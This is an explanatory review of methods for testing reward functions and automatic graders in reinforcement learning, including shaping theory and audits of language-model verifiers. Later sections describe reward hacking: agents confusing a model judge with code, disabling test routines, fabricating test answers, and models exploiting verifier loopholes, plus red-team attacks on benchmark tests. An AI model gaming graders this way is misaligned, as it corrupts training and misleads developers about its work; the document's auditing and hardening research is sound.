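A failure on any of the first four checks means the reward function has a problem, while a failure on any of the last four is only a warning. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, but criticised this one as hard to apply by hand, arguing that nobody can manually verify that a reward never encourages undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. That is true of the loophole check, but comparing a crash with a parked car takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and most of the published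 reward functions failed that check.

### Scoring the agreement

With more than a handful of trajectories, a tester needs a way to summarise how far the reward function agrees with a person. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the tester ranks the same set by return, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

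$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here *P* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X*₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and *Y*₀ is the number that only the person ties. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

The worked example uses the driving returns of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It adds a risky driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise, for an expected return of 4. The reward function therefore ranks the risky driver above the parked car, but most people would prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

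The reward function would favor deploying a car that crashes on one trip in ten, even though its score sounds respectable. The coefficient counts every pair equally, so a disagreement about crashing lowers the score no more than one about comfort. A tester should also read the list of reversed pairs.

The coefficient helped people choose between reward functions in a small experiment. Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 practitioners and gave them the Hungry-Thirsty task, in which an agent on a 4×4 grid must spend as little time hungry as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Participants saw 12 ranked trajectories and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% when they also saw the coefficients. The ranking came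 from the task's true performance measure rather than from a person, so it had none of the inconsistencies a real expert might introduce. The experiment also didn't count the time it takes to produce a ranking.

Designing a reward function from scratch is harder than choosing between two existing ones. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Agents trained on reward functions from the group that saw the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for the group that did not see it. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

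The choice of trajectories matters at least as much as the formula. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200, but Muslimani and colleagues had deliberately varied the behaviour in their sample by partly training agents on different reward functions. In CoastRunners, the game's score might have agreed perfectly with a person's ranking if every boat in the sample had raced around the course.

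### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

An agent rewarded only at the goal may take very long to reach it even once, so designers often add small rewards along the way. This is called *reward shaping*, and the bicycle's progress reward and the delivery robot's pad bonus are both examples. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses can't change the set of optimal policies.

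Their method gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, which can be any rough guess at how promising the state is. A step from *s* to *s′* then earns the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

in addition to its ordinary reward. The theorem states that a policy is optimal with these bonuses exactly when it is optimal without them.

The proof follows from adding up the bonuses along any trajectory *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

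$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)+\cdots$$

The terms γΦ(*s*₁), γ²Φ(*s*₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After *T* steps, only γ<sup>*T*</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) − Φ(*s*₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as the run goes on, which leaves −Φ(*s*₀). The bonuses therefore change the return of every trajectory from *s*₀ by the same amount. Every policy's expected return shifts by that amount too, so the policies keep the same ranking.

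Beyond the theorem itself, the proof shows that shaping leaves the gap between any two policies unchanged, because all policies shift equally. A policy with a regret of 3 before shaping therefore has a regret of 3 afterwards. If an episode ends after *T* steps, the term γ<sup>*T*</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) is not automatically zero, so an implementation must give the final state a potential of zero. Because the shift depends on the starting state, a tester must compare shaped returns only between trajectories that start in the same state.

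In the delivery robot's corridor, the designer can give the pad a potential of 1 and every other cell a potential of 0. Entering the pad then pays γ instead of 1, and leaving it costs 1. The robot leaves one step after it enters, so the cost is worth −γ when discounted back to the moment of entry, and the round trip earns nothing. Delivering still earns 10γ². The table gives the returns for γ = 0.95, where the original bonus made looping optimal:

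| Bonus | Return from delivering | Return from looping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for entering the pad | 10.03 | 10.26 |
| 0.95 for entering, −1 for leaving | 9.03 | 0 |
| 20 for entering, −20 for leaving | 10.03 | 10.26 |

The last row shows the effect of omitting the discount factor from the bonus, a mistake that people sometimes make, according to Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024). With a potential of 20 on the pad, the robot gains 20 on entering and loses 20 a step later, but that loss counts as only 19 when discounted to the moment of entry. The robot therefore gains a net 1 on every visit, and the original fault returns. With a potential of 1, the same mistake would add only 0.05 per visit, and delivery would remain optimal.

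A tester can catch such errors without reading the bonus code if the program logs bonuses separately from the main reward. The tester runs several trajectories from one starting state, including at least one that goes in circles, and adds up the discounted bonuses for each. On long runs the totals should be almost identical. For the bicycle they would have differed enormously. In practice the separate log is often missing. Of the eight shaped driving rewards that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, none came with an explicit description of which part was shaping and which was the true reward.

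Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form changes the optimal policy in at least one environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) showed that this remains true even when the designer knows certain things about how the environment behaves. A bonus without this form may still be harmless in a particular environment, as the pad bonus was at γ = 0.9, but the designer needs an argument specific to that environment.

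The theorem does not cover how fast the agent learns. A badly chosen potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can make the agent explore in the wrong places, so training may never find that policy. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one without bonuses whose initial value estimates are set according to the potential. A designer using an algorithm the proof covers can therefore put the hint in the initial estimates instead of the reward function, which gives the tester one less thing to check.

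According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robotics projects have relied on bonuses that are simpler than the safe form and lack its guarantee. The missing guarantee therefore isn't a fault in itself, but it means the tester has to go back to comparing trajectories.

Shaping theory also cannot repair a reward function that omits the goal. DeepMind (2020) describes the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. Clark and Amodei's description suggests a more basic problem, since the game did not directly reward progress around the course. If the targets were the only source of points, replacing them with potential-based bonuses would give every policy the same return and leave the agent nothing to learn. The designers would first have needed to add a reward for finishing.

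### How the designers tuned the numbers

Designers usually arrive at a reward function by trying one, watching what the agent learns, and changing the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that 22 of 24 experts had designed their latest reward function this way. The process removes the most obvious loopholes, which may be why Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic ones in published work on driving. But it also fits the reward function to the particular training setup the designers used.

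Booth and colleagues wrote 5,196 reward functions for the Hungry-Thirsty task, each consisting of four numbers: the reward for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. They trained ten agents on each function and ranked the functions by how long the agents avoided hunger. Then they changed one training setting and ranked the functions again. The two rankings would be similar if the quality of a reward function didn't depend on that setting.

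| What changed | Correlation between the rankings |
| --- | --- |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm, PPO to A2C | 0.25 |
| Learning algorithm, PPO to DDQN | −0.04 |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. The last two rows compare three common learning algorithms on a smaller set of 107 reward functions. How well a reward function worked in one setup was almost no help in predicting how well it would work in another.

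They then asked 30 experts, mostly doctoral students, to train the best agent they could in an hour. In 53% of cases the expert's final reward function was invalid, meaning that its optimal policy did worse at the task than the best possible policy in at least one arrangement of food and water. The share of valid reward functions fell from 83% when food and water were in adjacent corners to 47% when they were in opposite corners.

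One expert assigned a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for neither. The optimal policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each value seems sensible as a rating of its condition. An agent at the water is hungry but hardly ever thirsty, so it collects 0.3 on most steps, while walking to the food risks becoming thirsty as well and receiving −1. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts chose rewards by rating how good each condition is, although an agent maximises the total over time. The same kind of oversight led to the circling bicycle.

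Of the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy arrangement, 15 had overfitted. Each had earlier abandoned a reward function that did much better than their final one under at least one standard algorithm. One expert's abandoned function scored 138,092 with DDQN, while the submitted one scored 1,031.

These figures come from one small grid world with a known measure of success, so the exact percentages won't carry over to other tasks. The experts also had only an hour. But the failures occurred in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. In a larger task, designers would have to set more numbers, any of which could be wrong, and would have no exact solution to compare with.

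A tester can ask the designers for the reward function's history and the settings under which they tuned it. If nobody varied the discount factor or the algorithm, the tester can retrain with a few alternatives to see how fragile the result is. The tester should judge those runs by a separate measure, such as deliveries completed, because the return only measures how well the agent learned what the reward function encourages. Knox and colleagues consider it legitimate to tune a shaping bonus that the designers keep separate from the true reward, or to correct the true reward after a run changes the designers' understanding of the task. They object to changing the definition of success to help an algorithm reach it.

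### Distances between reward functions

Designers with several candidate reward functions may want to know how much the functions differ. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading, because doubling every reward or adding a potential-based bonus changes the numbers without changing the optimal policies. EPIC, which Adam Gleave and others published in 2021, removes the effect of any potential-based bonus and then measures how strongly the remaining rewards correlate over a chosen sample of steps. STARC, a family of distances that Joar Skalse and others published in 2024, also removes the effects of these bonuses and of scale, and comes with a proof that the distance bounds the worst-case regret from optimising one reward function when the other is correct.

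For the delivery robot, such a distance would be zero between a reward of 10 at the goal and the same reward with the repaired pad bonus. It would be positive between either of these and the faulty version, which has the original bonus. But it would also be zero between the faulty version and a copy with every number doubled. The distance measures only how far apart two reward functions are, so the designer can't use it to tell which one is correct.

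Muslimani and colleagues say that distances between reward functions need a ground-truth reward as a reference, which designers of a new task do not have. The alignment coefficient uses a person's ranking instead. Distances are useful when a trusted reward function already exists, for instance if a programmer has rewritten it to run faster and wants to confirm that nothing important changed. A large distance between two candidates can also prompt the tester to look for a pair of trajectories that the candidates rank in opposite orders and ask an expert which trajectory is better.

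Two reward functions with a distance of zero have the same optimal policies, but they may not train equally good agents, because a real training run may get closer to those policies with one function than with the other.

### Passing the checks and optimising anyway

A reward function that passes every check is still a proxy for what the designer wants, and Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable when all possible policies are considered. They also found that leaving some terms out of the reward, or ignoring fine distinctions between similar outcomes, usually doesn't prevent this.

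Trajectory checks are especially weak for situations that the sample doesn't contain. *Correlated Proxies* calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that an ordinary base policy produces. The proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches, and optimisation can move the agent into those situations. Replacing a hand-written reward with one learned from data does not avoid this problem. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* describes how a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy with large regret.

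The checks can also go out of date as agents improve. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the agents' capability through model size, action precision, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability and the true reward dropped sharply. A team that tests a reward function with a small agent may see steady improvement up to such a threshold, so it makes sense to repeat the comparisons with trajectories from each more capable agent.

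The strongest reply to Skalse and colleagues is that nobody optimises over all possible policies without limit. An operator who uses a reward function only to choose among five fixed controllers can compare each pair on the real task, and the theorem about unlimited choice does not apply. This reply is weaker for a neural network, because training can reach an enormous number of policies.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes limiting the optimisation instead. When an agent trains on a proxy, the true reward often rises at first and then falls, so the aim is to stop near the peak. Expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so a reward function can be treated as a direction in the space of those frequencies. If the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's, a training step within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction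 cannot reduce the true return. With θ = 30°, for example, steps up to 60° away are safe. Early steps tend to point almost straight along the proxy's direction, but later ones turn away from it because some actions are already as frequent or as rare as they can be. Training should stop when a step exceeds the limit.

Stopping there protects against the worst case but often gives up performance, because just past the stopping point the return would still have risen under almost all the candidate true rewards within the angle. The method also depends on knowing θ, the angle between the proxy and a true reward that nobody has written down. A designer who assumes 30° when the real angle is 50° will keep taking steps that may lower the true return while the proxy return continues to rise.

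## Checking automatic graders used to train language models

Unit tests are one kind of verifier for language models. For a mathematics problem, the verifier may be a program that compares the final number with an answer key. When no program can check the answer, a second language model can compare it with a reference answer or a list of criteria. Researchers call training on these grades *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

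A verifier is easier to test than a driving reward in one respect. It usually scores the whole answer as 1 or 0, so each score is either right or wrong, and a tester can count the wrong ones before any training. But testing is still difficult because a verifier has to handle anything a model might write.

For the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use such training tasks. The interviewees consistently said that the most important quality of a task is robustness against reward hacking, and one founder said that achieving it takes many iterations. A task typically costs $200 to $2,000 to make, and one estimate puts the computing cost of training on it at about $2,400, so a bad verifier can waste more money than the task cost to make.

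### From a grade to an update

In a common training algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times and the verifier grades every attempt. The algorithm then compares each grade *r* with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The result *A* is the attempt's *advantage*. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt gets the same grade, the model learns nothing from that problem.

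If the verifier accepts one of the model's eight attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65. If it accepts seven, each of those gets only 0.38. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts therefore has the most influence on problems where the model's other attempts fail.

### False accepts and false rejects

A *false accept* is a wrong answer that the verifier rewards, and a *false reject* is a correct answer that it doesn't reward. Barr and colleagues call a verifier sound if it has no false accepts and complete if it has no false rejects. False accepts teach the model to repeat wrong behaviour, while false rejects punish correct work, although a model can sometimes learn to avoid them. In one experiment, the verifier rejected correct answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

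*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, found that programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Nearly every answer they accept in mathematics is right, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, often because of formatting or notation. Unit tests written by people tend to err by accepting incorrect code, since no finite set of tests covers every input. Model-based verifiers also tend to accept wrong answers, and some approve answers that contain almost nothing.

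The harm from a given error rate depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 attempts it would reward:

| Attempts that are correct | Correct answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Share of rewards that go to wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 80% | 720 | 10 | 1.4% |

The first row is realistic, because several of Barber and Denain's interviewees were content with tasks that a model solves only 2% or 3% of the time. A tester who measures the verifier on easy problems could report that almost every reward is deserved, and the developers could then use the verifier on hard problems where most rewards are undeserved.

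### Known answers and altered ones

The simplest way to test a verifier is to give it answers the tester already knows are right or wrong. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) did this for a Meta benchmark in which an agent operates a simulated phone with email, messaging and shopping apps. The verifier takes the agent's actions that change something on the phone and compares them with a minimal correct sequence written by annotators. Details such as an email's ID must match exactly, while a language model judges whether text whose wording can vary is equivalent.

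Froger and colleagues altered the correct sequences in ways that should or should not change the verdict. In an email task, for instance, a reworded reply should still pass, but a reply to the wrong email should fail. A tester can easily generate many such cases and rerun them after every change to the verifier. They point out that these cases only cover behaviour that somebody anticipated, and may not resemble what a real agent does.

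They therefore also labelled 450 real runs by hand. The verifier matched the labels for 98% of runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. A language model that judged the whole run from a list of criteria matched the labels for only 72%, and almost half of the runs it accepted had failed.

When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier for training, an agent learned to exploit it. On search tasks, the agent filled its final message with increasingly complicated code, which confused the language model that judged the text. They fixed this by adding a check on the message's style. The 450 labelled runs came from existing models on the benchmark, so they were unlikely to contain a trick that an agent develops only by training against the verifier.

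### Fuzzing

*Fuzzing* means running a program on many automatically altered inputs to find those it handles badly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied it to verifiers for arithmetic, code, and tool calls (structured commands that a model sends to other software). The procedure takes tasks with known answers and alters the answers in specific ways, such as adding a contradictory result or changing a value in a tool call. It runs each altered answer through both the verifier under test and a stricter one, records the verdicts, and computes error rates from them. The answers to inspect are those that the verifier under test accepts and the stricter one rejects.

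Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers with mistakes that a programmer might plausibly make, then fixed them one check at a time:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted at first | Fix with the largest effect | After all fixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 83% | requiring a clearly marked final answer (83% to 23%) | 0% |
| Tool calls | 87% | checking the values as well as the field names (75% to 37%) | 0% |
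| Code | 55% | checking what the function returns, ignoring printed text (55% to 26%) | 0% |

The size of each effect depends on the order in which Ray added the fixes. The zeros show only that the known flaws are fixed, because Ray wrote the faulty verifiers, the strict ones and the altered answers.

Results on existing open-source tools are more informative. The library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number but never presented it as the final answer, so the library arguably just applies a looser standard. A stricter verifier accepted none of the ten and all 40 correct answers, although it failed to parse more of the cases. A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls because it could not parse any of them, and the set contained no correct calls that could have exposed the problem. Fuzzing needs correct answers as well as wrong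 ones, because otherwise a verifier that rejects everything gets a perfect score.

### Letting a model attack

A fuzzer makes only the kinds of changes its author thought of. A language model can look for others if the tester asks it to pass the verifier without solving the task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used this method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports. Each task comes with tests and a reference solution, which is the fix the project's developers adopted.

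Rajan attacked 49 of the tasks. The attacking model received the bug report, the tests that the fix had to pass, and the start of the reference solution, which it was told not to copy. It then proposed up to three fixes per task. When a fix passed the tests, Rajan ran it and the reference solution on 6 to 12 further inputs, and counted the fix as an exploit only if the results differed.

| Attacker | Tasks with an exploit | Tasks where the difference shows on an input from the bug report |
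| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference solution | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row. Each percentage is the share of tasks on which a particular attacker, with particular information and a limited number of tries, found an exploit. More tries also raise the percentage. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs, which together found exploits on 35 of the 49 tasks, or 71%. A reported percentage of hackable tasks means little without a description of the attacker, because a low figure may only show that the attacker was weak.

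A result that differs from the reference isn't always wrong, because a bug can have several valid fixes. The last column is therefore safer to rely on, since the bug report covers those inputs. The sample is also narrow, because all 49 tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects.

Running the fixes mattered a lot. Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, which would have given a rate of 28.6%, but on three of them it had only reproduced the reference solution. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference, 31% of its passing "exploits" matched it. Sometimes the shortest way to pass the tests is to fix the bug, and some of these models may also have memorised the fixes.

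Rajan then looked for the same fault in data that had already trained a model. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, had trained it on recorded runs that passed their tests. Of 873 such runs, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case that the task description mentioned. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 runs to be wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded. A second model reviewed the differences without seeing the first verdicts. Both models judged 6.4% of the runs to be wrong fixes, and at least one model did so for 10.5%. All the reviewers were models from a single family and no person labelled any of the cases, so agreement between the reviewers could reflect a shared mistake.

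### Repairing the verifier and attacking again

When an exploit gets a wrong fix past a verifier, the obvious repair is to add a test that the exploit fails. Rajan had a language model write such tests, but the reference solution failed 61.9% of them. Adding them would have made the verifier reject correct fixes.

Asking another model whether the repair works is also unreliable. In one run, a model rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan relied on such verdicts in the first version of the audit and reported nine of 11 tasks repaired. The safe procedure is to run every new test on the reference solution, which must pass, and on the exploit, which must fail. Using this procedure, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data.

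In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated the whole cycle. They first audited 1,860 tasks in which an agent works at a computer's command line. Three models that could not see the verifier's code found exploits in 409 (22%). A language model confirmed the exploits, and the researchers checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand and found no mistakes.

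The repair process begins by moving the verifier to a separate sandbox, so that the agent can't tamper with it, and copying over only the files the task requires. An attacking model that can read the verifier's code then looks for a way to pass without solving the task, and another model writes a fix. The fix must pass a review, must still accept earlier honest solutions, and must allow a fresh model to solve the task honestly. The attacker then tries again, for up to 15 rounds.

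Zeng and colleagues used a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, for the repairs and tested the result against stronger ones. On 102 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5 had these success rates:

| State of the tasks | Honest attempts | Attacks without extra information | Attacks with the verifier's code visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Verifier in a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
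| After all rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Repeated attacks were useful. Collecting up to 15 attacks and then making a single validated repair left the last figure at 83.3%. In one task, the attacker first disabled a comparison routine that the tests relied on, then overwrote its replacement, and later made up answers for the specific test cases. A single repair to the original verifier would not have stopped the later attacks, because nobody had thought of them yet.

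The checks on each repair were just as important. Without them, the repaired verifiers rejected correct work, and Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts fell to 71.2%.

Whether the repaired tasks are safe for training depends on which of the two attack rates is more relevant. A model in training normally cannot read the verifier's code, which suggests the 12.1% rate is more relevant. But it gets feedback on thousands of attempts, whereas Opus 5 had only three tries at each task, so its attack rate might be considerably higher. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the repaired tasks, so the question remains open.

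### Tests that reject correct work

Attacks on a grader reveal only false accepts. To find false rejects, a tester has to check whether any of the rejected answers were right. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such an audit. From the benchmark's 500 tasks, the company picked 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks.

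In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One test required a function with a specific name, so a correct fix that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description had not asked for. OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the 500 tasks in the benchmark.

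Engineers had already screened some of these tasks to avoid this problem. They selected the 500 from 1,699 tasks, with three people reviewing each one.

In training, a task whose tests reject every answer would only waste computing time, since the model learns nothing when all its attempts get the same grade. A task whose tests reject most correct answers is worse, because it rewards any answer that happens to meet an arbitrary requirement. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning referred to release notes describing a setting that the tests required but the task did not explicitly mention, so the tests were rewarding memory as well as programming skill.

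OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation after its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken. The audit found that some tests were too strict and others let incomplete fixes pass. A tester who looks for only one of these errors can easily make the other worse.

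### How much verifier error matters

Researchers disagree about how much a faulty verifier harms training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the language model Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the grades. For each problem, with probability *p*, they swapped passes and failures in the test results of all the model's attempts. With *p* up to 20%, the average final score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training with correct results, and at 30% it stayed within about two. The confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be somewhat larger.

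The formula for the advantage shows how the model can learn from such bad grades. Inverting every grade in a group turns each advantage *A* into −*A*. The average advantage is then

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

With *p* = 0.2, the average is 0.6*A*, which is smaller in magnitude than the correct value but has the same sign. The model takes more steps in the right direction than in the wrong one. At *p* = 0.5, the steps cancel out on average.

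*Rate or Fate?* (2026) extends this reasoning to verifiers that reject correct answers and accept wrong ones at different rates. It defines *J* as the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If *J* is positive, random errors mostly slow learning down. If *J* is zero or negative, more training doesn't help and may make the model worse. When grades are inverted with probability *p*, *J* is 1 − 2*p*. But a positive *J* doesn't guarantee a good result in a training run of limited length. Plesner and colleagues saw a substantial drop at *p* = 0.4, where *J* is still 0.2.

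In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimal numbers and made the verifier accept any answer that contained a particular word, even if the sum was wrong. When the word was a polite opening, the model began its answers with it, and its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was the name of a programming language, the model began writing code and inventing the code's output. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier, according to Gupta and Joshi. This kind of collapse can happen even when the verifier wrongly accepts very few answers at the start of training.

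The two results are compatible because the errors were different. Suppose two verifiers each accept 1% of wrong answers. The first accepts them at random, so the model cannot learn to exploit the error, and the rate stays at 1%. The second accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, which appears in 1% of the model's wrong answers before training. Those answers earn reward, so training makes the phrase more common, and eventually the verifier may accept nearly every answer. A tester who measured only the error rate before training could not tell the two verifiers apart.

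Systematic false rejects are less dangerous because the model can learn to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the model learned to avoid that format. It eventually became about as accurate as it did with a correct verifier, but took longer to get there.

Plesner and colleagues say that their experiments with inverted grades don't model a verifier's persistent blind spots. Real verifiers have them, so the title of their paper is broader than the experiments support. But not every systematic error ruins training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on other problems changed by only 0.20. The model never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. Random errors can also hurt performance. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the grades of individual attempts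 instead of whole groups, an error rate of 10% lowered the best score by about four points.

### Predicting which error a model will exploit

A model can only learn to exploit a flaw in the verifier if it sometimes hits that flaw by accident. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measure how often this happens for a given pattern, such as an opening phrase with no solution after it. They multiply the share of the model's answers that show the pattern by the share of those answers that the verifier accepts, and call the product the pattern's *exposure*.

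Suppose a training step uses 256 answers. A pattern of wrong answer that makes up 2% of them and passes the verifier 60% of the time earns about three undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that makes up 0.2% and passes 90% of the time earns about one every two steps. The second pattern exposes the more serious flaw in the verifier, but the model is likely to exploit the first one sooner.

Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main training runs against seven model-based verifiers. In 12 of them, the model began to exploit a pattern, and each time it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. Using the verifier's error rate alone would have identified that pattern in only six of those 12 runs. All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where an undeserved reward is often the only one in its group and so gets a large advantage.

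An important limitation of the method is that the small model in these experiments almost never produced the patterns naturally, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it to do so. Without that training, it exploited nothing within 300 steps. Exposure also predicts only which pattern comes first. In several runs another pattern later took over, so fixing the flaw most likely to be exploited may only change which one the model uses.

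A tester can also check which way a verifier errs when it compares good answers with bad ones. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a model explain why a security rule allowed or blocked an action. A program could calculate exactly which facts had mattered. One of their flawed verifiers checked only that the facts the model cited were enough to justify the decision, so the model wasn't penalized for citing extra ones. After training with this verifier, the model cited almost every fact. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

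Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The verifier that the model later exploited did so 21% of the time. A verifier with 30% random noise did so 31% of the time, but the noise only weakened learning and gave the model nothing to exploit. They could tell the two apart because the exploited verifier tended to score explanations above their true value. They could not predict the amount of damage because it varied too much between setups.

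These measurements describe the model before training, and training changes what it writes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates again on the model's own answers at the end, and recording the score from a more trustworthy verifier alongside the training reward throughout. If the reward rises while the trusted score falls, the model has probably learned to exploit a flaw in the grader. Using the trusted verifier for part of the training gives only limited protection. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, preventing collapse required a correct verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the word that had earned it undeserved rewards.

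## Testing the training program

A bug in the training program can produce a bad agent even when the reward function is right. Examining the agent is not a reliable way to find such bugs, because an agent can turn out well despite a bug or badly without one.

Suppose the programmer of the self-driving car mistypes the discount factor as 0.95 instead of 0.9. The program then computes a value of 20 for following the truck and about 36.7 for overtaking, so the car learns to overtake, just as it would with the correct factor. No test of that car on that road would reveal the mistake. On a road where overtakes succeeded only 90% of the time, however, the car should follow, but the faulty program would compute a value of 24.7 for overtaking and still train the car to overtake.

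A correct program can fail because of an unlucky seed, for example when the car's first few overtakes all end in collisions. It can also fail because its settings don't suit the task. In *µPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) used the popular learning algorithm PPO with default settings to train Humanoid, a simulated human-shaped robot. The success rate stayed near zero over repeated runs, and they dropped the combination from their study.

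### Common faults

Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, read 761 posts and bug reports from the websites Stack Overflow and GitHub. They looked for faults specific to reinforcement learning with neural networks and found 27, which they sorted into 11 types in four groups. They then asked 19 developers and researchers which types they had met. The table gives one type from each group:

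| Group | Example of a fault | Had met it | Called it major and hard to fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction with the environment | the program misses the end of an episode | 58% | 5% |
| Exploration | the agent never tries random actions | 89% | 63% |
| Network updates | the program updates the wrong network | 84% | 37% |
| Output layer | the last layer forces values into the wrong range | 58% | 0% |

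The exploration fault comes from a Stack Overflow question by a developer who was training an agent for CartPole, a task in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. The agent's reward stopped improving while it was still low. The agent always took the action that its network rated highest, so it never learned what the other actions would earn. The accepted answer made the agent sometimes choose a random action, with a probability that halves every 30 episodes. The original code ran without an error message, and the low reward could equally have come from a difficult task or a poor reward function.

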